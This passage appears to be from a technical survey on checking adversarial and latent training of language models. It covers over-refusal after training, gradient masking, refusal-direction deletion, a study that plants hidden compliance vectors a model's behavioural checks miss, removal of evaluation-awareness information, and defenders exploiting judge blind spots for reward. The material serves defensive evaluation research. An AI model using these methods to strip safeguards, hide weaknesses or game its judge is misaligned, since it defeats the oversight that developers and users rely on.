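The 99.8% benign compliance in the table is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from requests that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose. Liu and colleagues got a very different result when they compared Self-RedTeam with the latent method of Sheshadri and colleagues on two standard sets of benign prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks ↓ | DAN attacks ↓ | XSTest benign compliance ↑ | WildJailbreak benign compliance ↑ | AlpacaEval 2 ↑ |
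|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 67.5 | 54.0 | 92.4 | 98.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, latent training | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 82.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 86.4 | 39.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, latent training | 22.8 | 0.0 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 32.2 |

The latent-trained Llama answered only one of XSTest's 250 benign questions (0.4%). In the same comparison, Llama with Self-RedTeam answered 94.8% of these questions and Qwen with Self-RedTeam answered 96.4%, though more attacks succeeded.

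The latent-trained model answered most of the jailbreak-like prompts and refused the plain questions, the reverse of AdvGame's over-refusal on Llama. A team that had learned from AdvGame to watch WildJailbreak's benign prompts would have seen 82.4% compliance and might have accepted the drop.

The geometry of the activations suggests why this happens. Suppose a harmful prompt x_h and a benign prompt x_b have activations closer together than ε:

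‖f(x_h) − f(x_b)‖ ≤ ε

If the perturbation is allowed to be large enough, the adversary can move a harmful prompt's activations exactly onto those of a benign prompt. Training then requires the model to refuse at that point, even though the same activations should produce an answer for the benign prompt. The model has to get one of the two prompts wrong unless its earlier layers learn to move their activations further apart.

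As a simplified example, suppose activations are positions on a line, with a harmful request at 1, a harmless question that sounds harmful at 0.4 and an ordinary question at −1. If training perturbs the harmful request by up to ε = 0.3, the model must refuse everything between 0.7 and 1.3, so it can still answer both harmless questions. With ε = 0.8, it must refuse everything between 0.2 and 1.8, including the harmless question at 0.4. A benchmark of ordinary questions would show no loss, because the question at −1 is outside both ranges.

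XSTest's questions are short and contain words such as "kill", so they probably lie close to the plain harmful requests that latent training perturbs. Long role-play prompts may lie further away. Sheshadri and colleagues mixed general conversations into training as benign data, but these do little to protect borderline cases. Nobody has measured these distances in the models that Liu and colleagues tested, so this remains a hypothesis. The settings may also help explain the collapse, since Liu and colleagues note that the method is sensitive to the choice of layers and doesn't transfer easily between model families. Latent training can cause this collapse when it is poorly set up, but it may not do so in every setup.

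*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports further losses from latent training. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.4% to 45.8% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, but only from 63.0% to 61.3% on MMLU. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can keep its score while losing much of its ability to write an answer. Llama-2-7B's score on a set of benign requests fell from 78% to 13%.

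Le and colleagues propose a gentler variant with no mention of harm. They train the model to agree with 45 statements about good character traits and disagree with 21 about bad ones, while an adversary perturbs the activations to make it give the opposite answer. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, while the GSM8K score stayed at 73.7%. This is a very good result for at most ten minutes of training on 66 statements. The same method helped much less on Llama-2-7B, where GCG's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%.

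The gentler method didn't solve over-refusal either. On a hard set of benign prompts that seem harmful, the model trained with standard latent training refused 99.6%, and the model trained with the personality version refused 97.3%. This difference is too small to be useful, though Le and colleagues present it as better calibration.

### When the search is too weak

The opposite mistake is to train against an adversary that finds too few of the perturbations that make the model fail. Researchers on image classifiers described several cases of this years before latent training was applied to language models, and three are relevant here.

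*Catastrophic overfitting* happens mostly when the adversary takes a single large step:

δ = ε × sign(∇L)

A one-step adversary needs little compute, but it relies on the loss rising in a straight line. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is 1 + sin(πδ). At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and rising. One full-size step lands at δ = 1, where the loss is 1 again, so the adversary has not increased it. Two steps of 0.25 land at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 2. Training can give the loss this shape, since a one-step adversary then can't increase it.

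*Fast is better than free* (2020) named the failure and reported that accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. At the same time, accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises rapidly (*SORA*, 2026). A team that measured accuracy only against the training attack would therefore see its best results just as the model lost its robustness. In the experiments of *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), one-step training ended with 0.00% accuracy under a multi-step attack, compared with about 50% for ten-step training.

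Starting from a random perturbation can delay the collapse without preventing it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th, so a short run could end before the problem appears. *Fast is better than free* addresses this by running a multi-step attack on a small batch of training data throughout the run and stopping when accuracy under that attack falls.

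The evidence for this sudden collapse comes from image classifiers, but *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in language models. He, Lin and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for latent training of language models that classify text. With eight steps, the adversary's search uses about two thirds of that computation, so they ran the search on a smaller copy of the model with some neurons removed and applied the perturbations to the full model.

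When the search for perturbations used a copy of the model with a quarter of its neurons removed, the strength of the defence depended heavily on which neurons were removed. In a test on film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, GCG attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model and 26% of the time after training with a search on the full model. When the copy lacked the least important quarter of its neurons, the attacks succeeded 33% of the time. When it lacked a random quarter, they succeeded 95% of the time. The perturbations that worked on that copy no longer worked on the full model, so training against them gave almost no protection. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high with both copies.

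The less compute-intensive method can be useful if applied carefully. The full recipe also trains far fewer parameters, and it cut computation per step by 29.6% on average. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 15% of the time against it, compared with 2% after standard latent training and 97% with no defence. Protecting only the last token of the text worked badly because later layers pick up information from the other perturbed tokens, so He and colleagues had to protect the last 20.

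In *gradient masking*, the search fails because the gradient is no longer a useful guide, even though the weaknesses remain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can cause this: making the gradient missing or wrong, making it random, or making it vanish or explode across many repeated computations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and broke seven of them with attacks designed to work around these problems.

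Latent training has the same risk because its adversary depends entirely on gradients. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that handling invalid numbers was key to stable training. If a program replaces an invalid gradient with zero, the adversary's perturbation does not change on that example, and the model appears to resist the attack.

One sign of masking is a blind search that beats a gradient-guided one. With He and colleagues' efficient defence on Qwen2.5-3B, random strings of tokens fooled the classifier 38% of the time, while GCG fooled it 26% of the time. They suspect that the random strings exploited a bias towards positive labels that GCG did not fully expose. They may well be right, and the result doesn't prove masking. Either way, a team that tested only with GCG would have underestimated how easy the model was to fool.

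*Robust overfitting*, which Rice and colleagues described in image classifiers in 2020, is slower. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its resistance on new images peaks partway through training and then declines. This can happen however strong the adversary is, because the model memorises how to resist attacks on particular examples. The training curve can't show the decline, so the check is to attack a separate set of examples at every checkpoint and keep the checkpoint that resists best.

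Sheshadri, Liu, Le and their colleagues all report results for finished language models, which can't show whether robustness peaked earlier in training. The backdoor experiments of Casper and colleagues are a reason to check, because the point at which training stopped affected whether a backdoor grew weaker or stronger.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how training uses what the adversary finds. Their method, WARDEN, perturbs the input embeddings and gives more weight to the examples on which the perturbation does most damage. It does this by minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data that stay within a set distance of the original:

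min over θ of [ max over Q close to P of E_Q(adversarial loss) ]

P is the original distribution of training examples and Q is the reweighted one. Reweighting should stop many easy prompts from hiding a few hard ones in the average. But the weights depend on the loss the adversary found. If gradient masking hides the model's weakness on some prompt, that prompt looks easy and gets less weight than before.

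### Weaknesses that move to another place

Even a strong search covers only the layers and directions that the developer chose. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examined how training at the fourth layer affected the rest of Llama-2-7B. The study compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and split the differences into independent components, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Latent training concentrated refusal in the first two components, which explained 54% and 20% of the variation after training, compared with about 49% and 5% in the original model.

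A concentrated signal may be easier to remove. If r is a vector of length 1 that points along the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, an attacker with access to the activations can delete that direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

After this deletion, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for a model trained with embedding perturbations. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so latent training may not have weakened the model, but it clearly did worse than perturbing the embeddings.

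The latent-trained model resisted the vector computed from the original model better than it resisted its own. A team that reused an attack saved before training would therefore have overestimated the benefit of latent training. The vector from the latent-trained model was also the most effective one against all three models, which suggests that latent training partly makes the refusal direction easier to find. Abbas and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of deletion.

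Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that a model's most vulnerable layer moves after robustness training. A team that both trains and tests at layer 8 may therefore be testing the one place where the model is now strong.

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to show how fragile a model can be internally while still behaving safely. They trained each of three small open models to refuse harmful requests as usual but to comply when a fixed vector was added at one middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation there. Other loss terms kept ordinary answers close to the original model's and pulled the hidden activations towards those of a harmful model.

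The usual checks did not distinguish the altered models from the originals. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often, and the differences on jailbreak prompts were inconsistent. A probe that Jiang and colleagues had trained on the original model to recognise harmful answers gave both versions almost identical scores. Perturbations inside the model clearly distinguished the two. The first row below uses a 16-step search that was given the size of the planted vector but not its direction.

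| Test | Gemma 2 2B, original | Altered | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Altered | Qwen 2.5 3B, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after an optimised perturbation | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
| Harmful answers after a push along the harmful direction | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

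Random perturbations of the same size as the optimised one produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models weren't fragile to just any perturbation of that size. The weakness was also very local. On Gemma, the 6% perturbation worked only at layer 13.

Jiang and colleagues made these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training, latent or otherwise, produces them. Their audit of four released models with safety training found no large weakness. The clearest sign of one was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts after a push along the harmful direction and with 8 after a random push. The study shows that a model can give safe answers and have a clean probe score despite a serious internal weakness, but how often this happens in practice is still unknown.

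Such a weakness can matter even when a user can only type prompts. GCG succeeded on 52% of requests on the altered Llama and 16% on the original. Jiang and colleagues tested only one model family, so this result justifies further prompt testing but can't replace it.

### Sweeping the steps, sizes and layers

A team can check a latent-trained model by freezing its weights, varying the adversary's limits one at a time, and comparing the results with the original model's.

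The team should first test the search by doubling the number of steps until the attack success rate stops rising, and by repeating it from several random starting points, keeping the worst result for each prompt. If one start has a 5% chance of finding a prompt's weakness, 20 independent starts have a 64% chance. If success keeps rising well beyond the number of steps used in training, the training adversary was too weak. The team should also run a search that doesn't use gradients, since gradient masking won't stop it.

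Next, increase the size of the perturbation until the attack has to win. There is always such a size. Take another prompt with the same number of tokens that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". Once ε is at least as large as the distance between the two prompts' activations, the adversary can replace one set with the other, and the model must then begin with "Sure" too. If both sets have length R, they are at most 2R apart, so a limit of 200% of the activation length is always enough. These invented figures show the share of prompts on which the attack produces that opening:

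| Limit, as a share of activation length | 2% | 5% | 20% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 3% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Defender B | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

At 200%, a successful perturbation certainly exists for Defender B, but the search found one for only 4% of prompts. The search is therefore failing, and the team can't treat B's low figures at 2% and 5% as evidence that B is safer until it has repaired the search. One way to confirm the failure is to start the search from the known solution, the difference between the two prompts' activations. If the attack then succeeds, the gradients had been moving the search in the wrong direction.

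Large perturbations can also wreck the model's language, so the opening word alone isn't evidence of a harmful answer. A judge should score the full replies, and each optimised perturbation should be compared with a random one of the same size, as in the audit by Jiang and colleagues. If the optimised perturbations succeed more often, the adversary has found a specific weakness, but if both succeed equally often, the model is breaking down.

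Then repeat the sweep at other layers, including some that training never perturbed, and recompute any attack vectors from the trained model. Testing every layer at one or two sizes is better than testing one layer at many, given how narrow the weakness in Gemma was. To compare layers, Jiang and colleagues use a score that divides the safety lost by the size of the perturbation:

vulnerability = max(0, safety before − safety after) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

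At the layer with the planted weakness, the altered models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals. But an openly harmful model scores nearly zero because it has no safety left for a perturbation to remove, so a team should always read the score alongside the model's rate of harmful answers without perturbation.

The final check is to run benign prompts through a model trained at each value of ε. Besides the benign prompts from XSTest and WildJailbreak, the test should include tasks that require a written solution, such as arithmetic problems. If compliance on one of these sets drops sharply between two values of ε while the attack success rate barely moves, the larger value adds refusals with little gain in robustness. The largest ε that avoids such a drop is a sensible choice if the sweep at that setting shows a real gain over the original model.

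## Checking that information trained out of a model is really gone

A developer may want to remove a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user. Perturbing activations only trains the model to answer well despite the perturbation. Domain-adversarial training does try to remove the information, by changing the activations until the classifier used in training can no longer read it from them, but a new classifier often still can.

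### How domain-adversarial training works

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe a network with three parts. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. A task classifier uses the representation to predict the label that matters, such as whether a product review is positive. A domain classifier uses it to predict where the input came from, such as film reviews or book reviews. The combined objective is

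E = L_task − λ L_domain

The two L terms are the classifiers' average losses, and λ is the weight on the domain loss. The encoder and the task classifier minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it by minimising its own loss.

Each training step updates both classifiers to reduce their own losses. The gradient reversal layer of Ganin and Lempitsky multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. With learning rate μ, the encoder's weights θ therefore change by

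−μ (∇L_task − λ ∇L_domain)

where both gradients are taken with respect to θ. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the encoder also loses information that the task needs.

Ganin and colleagues estimate the distance between the two domains as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the domain classifier's error rate. The distance is 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes and 0 when it is wrong half the time, so a successful run ends with the domain classifier performing at chance.

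### Two explanations for a classifier at chance

If a domain classifier performs at chance, the information may be gone, or this classifier may just be unable to detect it. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that can only output the same answer for every input. The measured distance between any two domains is then zero, however different they are.

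A capable classifier can also fall behind the encoder. Suppose the representation contains a number that is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the encoder randomly keeps or swaps the signs after each classifier update. A classifier that learned the previous version is right half the time on average, which again looks as if the information has been removed. But if the encoder is frozen at any point, a new classifier can learn the current signs and be right every time. This sign swapping is a form of the cycling found in unstable games.

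Accuracy well below chance is also a warning. Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for raising the domain loss without limit, so training can produce a classifier that is wrong 90% of the time, and reversing its answers would give 90% accuracy. In *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*, Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) instead tried penalising the difference between the adversary's loss and the loss from random guessing, so that the encoder does best when the adversary is at chance.

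### What new classifiers recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how reliably an adversary's chance-level accuracy shows that information has been removed. They trained encoders on Twitter messages to predict either whether a message was positive or negative, or whether it had mentioned another user. Emojis supplied the positive and negative labels and were then removed from the text. The adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age, each reduced to two categories. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and words, so dialect gave strong clues to them.

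Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the encoder's representations of the same messages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and attribute | Attribute accuracy of new classifier, encoder trained without adversary | Attribute accuracy of new classifier, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy without adversary | Task accuracy with adversary |
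|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

Adversarial training eliminated 59% of the new classifier's advantage over guessing for sentiment and race, but only 16% for gender. Removal would have looked complete both times to a team watching the adversary used in training, because the adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in all four cases, including 49.0% for sentiment and race.

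New classifiers could still read the attributes from the encoder's own training messages, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not simply memorised how to hide race in those messages. On 166,000 messages that the encoder had never seen, race accuracy for the sentiment encoder was 59.7%, higher than the 56.0% in the table.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries stronger than the standard one, which has 300 hidden units and λ = 1. The next table gives the new classifier's accuracy, in percent, for some of these settings.

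| Adversary in training | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| Standard | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| 500 hidden units | 56.7 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| 5,000 hidden units | 56.2 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Five adversaries with different random starts gave the most consistent improvement, but no setting removed the attributes completely. The 5,000-unit adversary left age at least as readable as it was with no adversary. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier never rose above chance, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Resetting the adversary's weights at intervals, adding layers and adding dropout didn't improve on these results.

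Other groups found the same gap. Friedrich and colleagues wanted to convert medical notes into representations that hospitals could share without exposing patients' details. Joint training with gradient reversal never made the representations resistant enough to the adversary.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to remove information about sex, tissue type, measurement platform and source dataset. The adversary received five updates for every two adversarial updates to the encoder. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, which suggested that the removal had worked. But a logistic regression trained on the finished representations still recovered considerable information about these attributes. Its accuracy generally fell as the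 adversary's weight increased, though not steadily, so the training had removed some of the information.

### Why information survives

In both cases, the adversary's failure is more likely due to the encoder changing during training than to limited capacity, which Paul and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. The new classifiers had a fixed encoder to learn from, while five updates per step evidently weren't enough to keep up with a changing one. Limited capacity fits poorly with the results above, because Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier had the same architecture as their adversary, and the logistic regression was far simpler than Paul and colleagues' adversary.

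The adversary's capacity matters more in a language model. Ganin and colleagues' guarantee requires the adversary, their domain classifier, to be able to represent every function that the task classifier can. If the encoder is the first half of a language model, the rest of the model acts as the task classifier. A small adversary can represent far fewer functions than the rest of the model, so later layers may be able to use information that the adversary can't detect.

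Adversarial training also seems to remove information less reliably from rare inputs. Elazar and Goldberg found that messages contained rarer words when the new classifiers consistently identified the writer's race than when the classifiers disagreed. They suggest that the encoder had too few updates on those words. A safety team should therefore test unusual prompts separately.

Sometimes the task itself needs the information being removed. Suppose 80% of prompts in group A are harmful, compared with 20% in group B. If the representation contains nothing about the group, the task classifier must label the same share p of prompts harmful in both groups. Its error rate is then at least |0.8 − p| on group A and |p − 0.2| on group B. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average of the two groups' error rates is at least 30%.

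Zhao and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers partial removal:

error_A + error_B ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_representations)²

Each d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the groups, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. With complete removal in the example above, it gives a minimum error of about 0.14, much weaker than the 0.6 from direct counting. The bound is useful because it shows that the minimum error rises as the representations become more alike. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are fundamentally flawed when the groups have different label distributions.

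Task accuracy alone can show that removal has failed. Elazar and Goldberg tested unbalanced data, with splits such as 80% of positive messages from one group and 80% of negative messages from the other. With the standard adversary, sentiment accuracy on the race data was 76.8%. If that data had the 80% split in testing as well as training, a representation with no information about race could have supported an accuracy of at most 70%.

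Matching label shares doesn't make removal safe either. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one domain contains numbers from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The other contains numbers from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct on both domains. Adding 1 to every number in the first domain and subtracting 1 from every number in the second makes both fill the range from 0 to 1, so no classifier can tell the domains apart. But each point now has opposite labels in the two domains, so any label classifier's error rates on them add up to exactly 1.

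Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used domain-adversarial training on images of digits. Accuracy on the new collection of images rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original labelled collection kept improving.

### Removing linear information exactly

For linear classifiers, a developer can replace the adversary with a formula. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can't improve on a constant prediction if, and only if, every class has the same average representation. "Improve" here refers to any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss used to train logistic regression. The formula makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

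r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

μ is the overall average. W rescales the representations so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. P keeps only the part that lies along the differences between class averages, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out.

LEACE doesn't use an adversary, so it avoids the instability of an adversarial game and the risk that the adversary falls behind. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was about 100 times faster than a method that used an adversarial game for the same purpose.

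The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose group A's representations are split equally between the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B's between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. Even a linear rule can be more accurate than guessing here, since assigning a point to group A only when its coordinates add up to more than 1 is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find that rule, because its training loss is lowest when it gives every point the same probability.

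Averages that are equal overall can also still differ within each task class. In the biographies experiment, LEACE cut a measure of the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the altered representations raised it to 0.158. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removal across the whole dataset from removal within each task class.

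Later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they may recover what LEACE hides from a linear classifier. *LEACE* applies the formula at every layer in turn, but conjectures that no practical edit can block all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. Removing information that a model needs also makes its predictions worse. In the paper's experiment, removing linear information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

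### Uses in safety fine-tuning

Few published safety fine-tuning methods use an objective of this kind. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) contains the closest recent example, a version of LIRA based partly on domain-adversarial training. It aims to stop a model from acting on instructions that call for dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar train a classifier to recognise these instructions from the model's activations, freeze it, and then train earlier layers to lower the probability the classifier assigns to them. They retrain the classifier to convergence before each round.

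This method sharply reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a test of cybersecurity knowledge, with negligible loss on general computing. Fully retraining the classifier between rounds should reduce the lag that affects ordinary gradient reversal. Within a round, though, a falling loss shows only that one frozen classifier no longer recognises the instructions. The knowledge may also survive elsewhere in the weights, as supposedly removed biology knowledge had when Sheshadri and colleagues restored it by retraining on two examples.

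*SafeInt* (2025) uses a classifier in the opposite direction, shifting the activations of jailbreak prompts until the classifier labels them unsafe, so that the model should treat them like openly harmful requests. The paper warns that with limited training data, the classifier's boundary may differ from the model's own, and adds a second training objective to compensate.

### Testing the frozen model with new probes

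The basic test is to freeze the model and train new probes on its activations:

1. Collect new examples and record the activations. Keep all examples from one user or prompt template in the same split.
2. Train a linear probe, then small and large neural networks, each from several random starts. Choose the best on validation data and report its accuracy on a separate test set.
3. Run the same probes on the model from before the removal. If they can't read the attribute there, they are too weak to show that training removed it.
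4. Compare the accuracy with the base rate, meaning the score from always guessing the more common value, and with a control task.

A team can also resume training the original adversary on the frozen model, as Friedrich and colleagues recommend, but this shouldn't replace new probes, because a stalled adversary may not improve even if the model still contains the information.

Comparing probes of different sizes helps to identify the problem. Here are three made-up models, each with an adversary that ended training at 50%:

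| | New linear probe | New small network | New large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Model B | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| Model C | 50% | 64% | 78% |

Model A shows no sign of the attribute. In Model B the attribute is easy to read, probably because the adversary didn't keep up with the model during training, so the fix is to train the adversary more thoroughly. In Model C the attribute has survived in a nonlinear form, as it could after LEACE, and removing it takes a more capable adversary.

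Larger probes carry a different risk because they can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the word and remembering its label. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about how the representation encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Dropout didn't reliably increase selectivity, but shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units raised it from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

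In a removal test, the random labels should be assigned to whatever the probe might recognise, such as individual writers. Elazar and Goldberg's gender and age data came from only 436 users. If some users' messages appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could have recognised a writer's style and recalled the label. Giving each user a random gender would show how much of the probe's accuracy could come from this. High accuracy on these random labels doesn't prove that the attribute is gone, since a representation that identifies individuals also reveals their attributes.

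*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's reasoning will help the model solve a task. A state's position in the reasoning partly predicts this, so the paper includes two controls. One assigns a random label to each position, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A safety team could run the same controls with prompt templates in place of positions, to check whether its probe detects anything beyond the template.

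The labels for the attribute also need checking. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish test prompts from real use. At every layer, the standard probes labelled more than 94% of real-use prompts written in benchmark format as tests, so they were mostly detecting format. Training with such a probe as the adversary could remove information about formatting and leave the model able to recognise a test.

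Finally, the team should repeat the test within each task class (for instance, on harmful prompts alone) and at other layers and token positions, because an adversary that reads one position at one layer provides no evidence about the others.

### Converting accuracy into bits

Probe accuracy also gives a minimum for how much information remains. An attribute with two equally common values carries 1 bit. A probe's guess comes from the representation, so it can't contain more information about the attribute than the representation does. If the guess is right a share a of the time, then

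information remaining ≥ 1 − h(a)

h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

h(a) is the most uncertainty that a guess with this accuracy can leave. At 60% accuracy, h is 0.97, so at least about 0.03 bits remain. At 75% it is 0.81, so at least 0.19 bits remain. Elazar and Goldberg's 56.0% and 63.1% for race correspond to at least 0.01 and 0.05 bits.

Such small figures aren't necessarily reassuring. A probe would also score 60% if the attribute were perfectly readable on a fifth of prompts and absent from the rest. In that case, 0.2 bits remain on average, and the attribute is fully exposed on the prompts where it is readable. A better bound uses the probe's test loss, measured in bits:

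information remaining ≥ H − test loss

H is the attribute's entropy, which is 1 bit when the two values are equally common. If a probe assigns probability 1 to the correct value on the readable fifth of examples and 1/2 to each value on the rest, its loss is 0.8 bits, so this bound gives the full 0.2 bits. The bound also works for unbalanced attributes.

Weak signals can also add up across messages. If a probe is right 60% of the time on each message and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 messages from the same source is right about 98% of the time. A model that handles long conversations could combine clues in a similar way.

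Sampling error can also make a probe appear to find information that is gone. With 200 balanced test examples, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so 56% accuracy could easily be chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 points and 56% is clear evidence of a leak. Accuracy at chance is always weaker evidence of removal than clearly above-chance accuracy is of a leak, because a better probe might still find the information.

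A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. In *LEACE*'s experiments on BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes read it best at earlier layers. To test whether leftover information affects behaviour, a team can erase the direction a linear probe found and check whether the model's answers change more than they do when a random direction is erased.

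## Checking the judge that scores both players

A classifier trained as an adversary can end training at chance accuracy even though the information it should detect is still present. The judge in attacker–defender training can similarly become worse at recognizing harm, and its errors matter more because its verdicts set both players' rewards. The judge can flag a harmless answer (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a miss), and the players can learn to exploit either error when it earns them reward.

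The attacker earns reward when the judge mistakenly flags a harmless answer. If the attacker finds prompts that tend to cause this mistake, it can keep using them, and the defender learns to avoid those harmless answers. The likely result is over-refusal, which a test with benign prompts can detect.

When the judge misses a harmful answer, it rewards the defender, and the game has no way to correct the mistake. The attacker earns nothing for drawing out the answer, so training doesn't reinforce the attack or push the defender to change. Harm that the judge can't detect may therefore last through the whole run.

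Suppose the defender loses one point for each flagged answer and gains h points for each answer that looks helpful. The judge flags 90% of plainly harmful answers, 40% of harmful answers that open with an apology, and 1% of refusals. On average, a plainly harmful answer outscores a refusal only if h is above 0.89, but opening with an apology lowers that threshold to 0.39. Apologies are a realistic weak point, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

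### How measured success can halve with no gain in safety

Let p be the true attack success rate, d the judge's detection rate (the share of harmful answers it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless answers it flags). The judge then reports

measured rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose p stays at 10% and f at 1% throughout training. At the start, the judge detects 90% of harmful answers:

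0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%

The attacks then change, and the defender's harmful answers take a form that the judge handles badly. Its detection rate falls to 40%:

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 4.9%

The measured rate has halved, but the defender gives as many harmful answers as before.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can solve for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

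Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The formula gives 10% in both rounds if the values of d and f are right. But teams usually measure a judge's error rates once, on answers collected before the run. If the team still assumes 90% detection in the second round, the formula gives 4.4%, and the false improvement looks more credible because the team has applied a correction.

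The correction also magnifies any error in the measured rate, because it divides that error by d − f. If a judge flags 55% of harmful answers (d) and 45% of harmless ones (f), an error of one percentage point becomes an error of ten.

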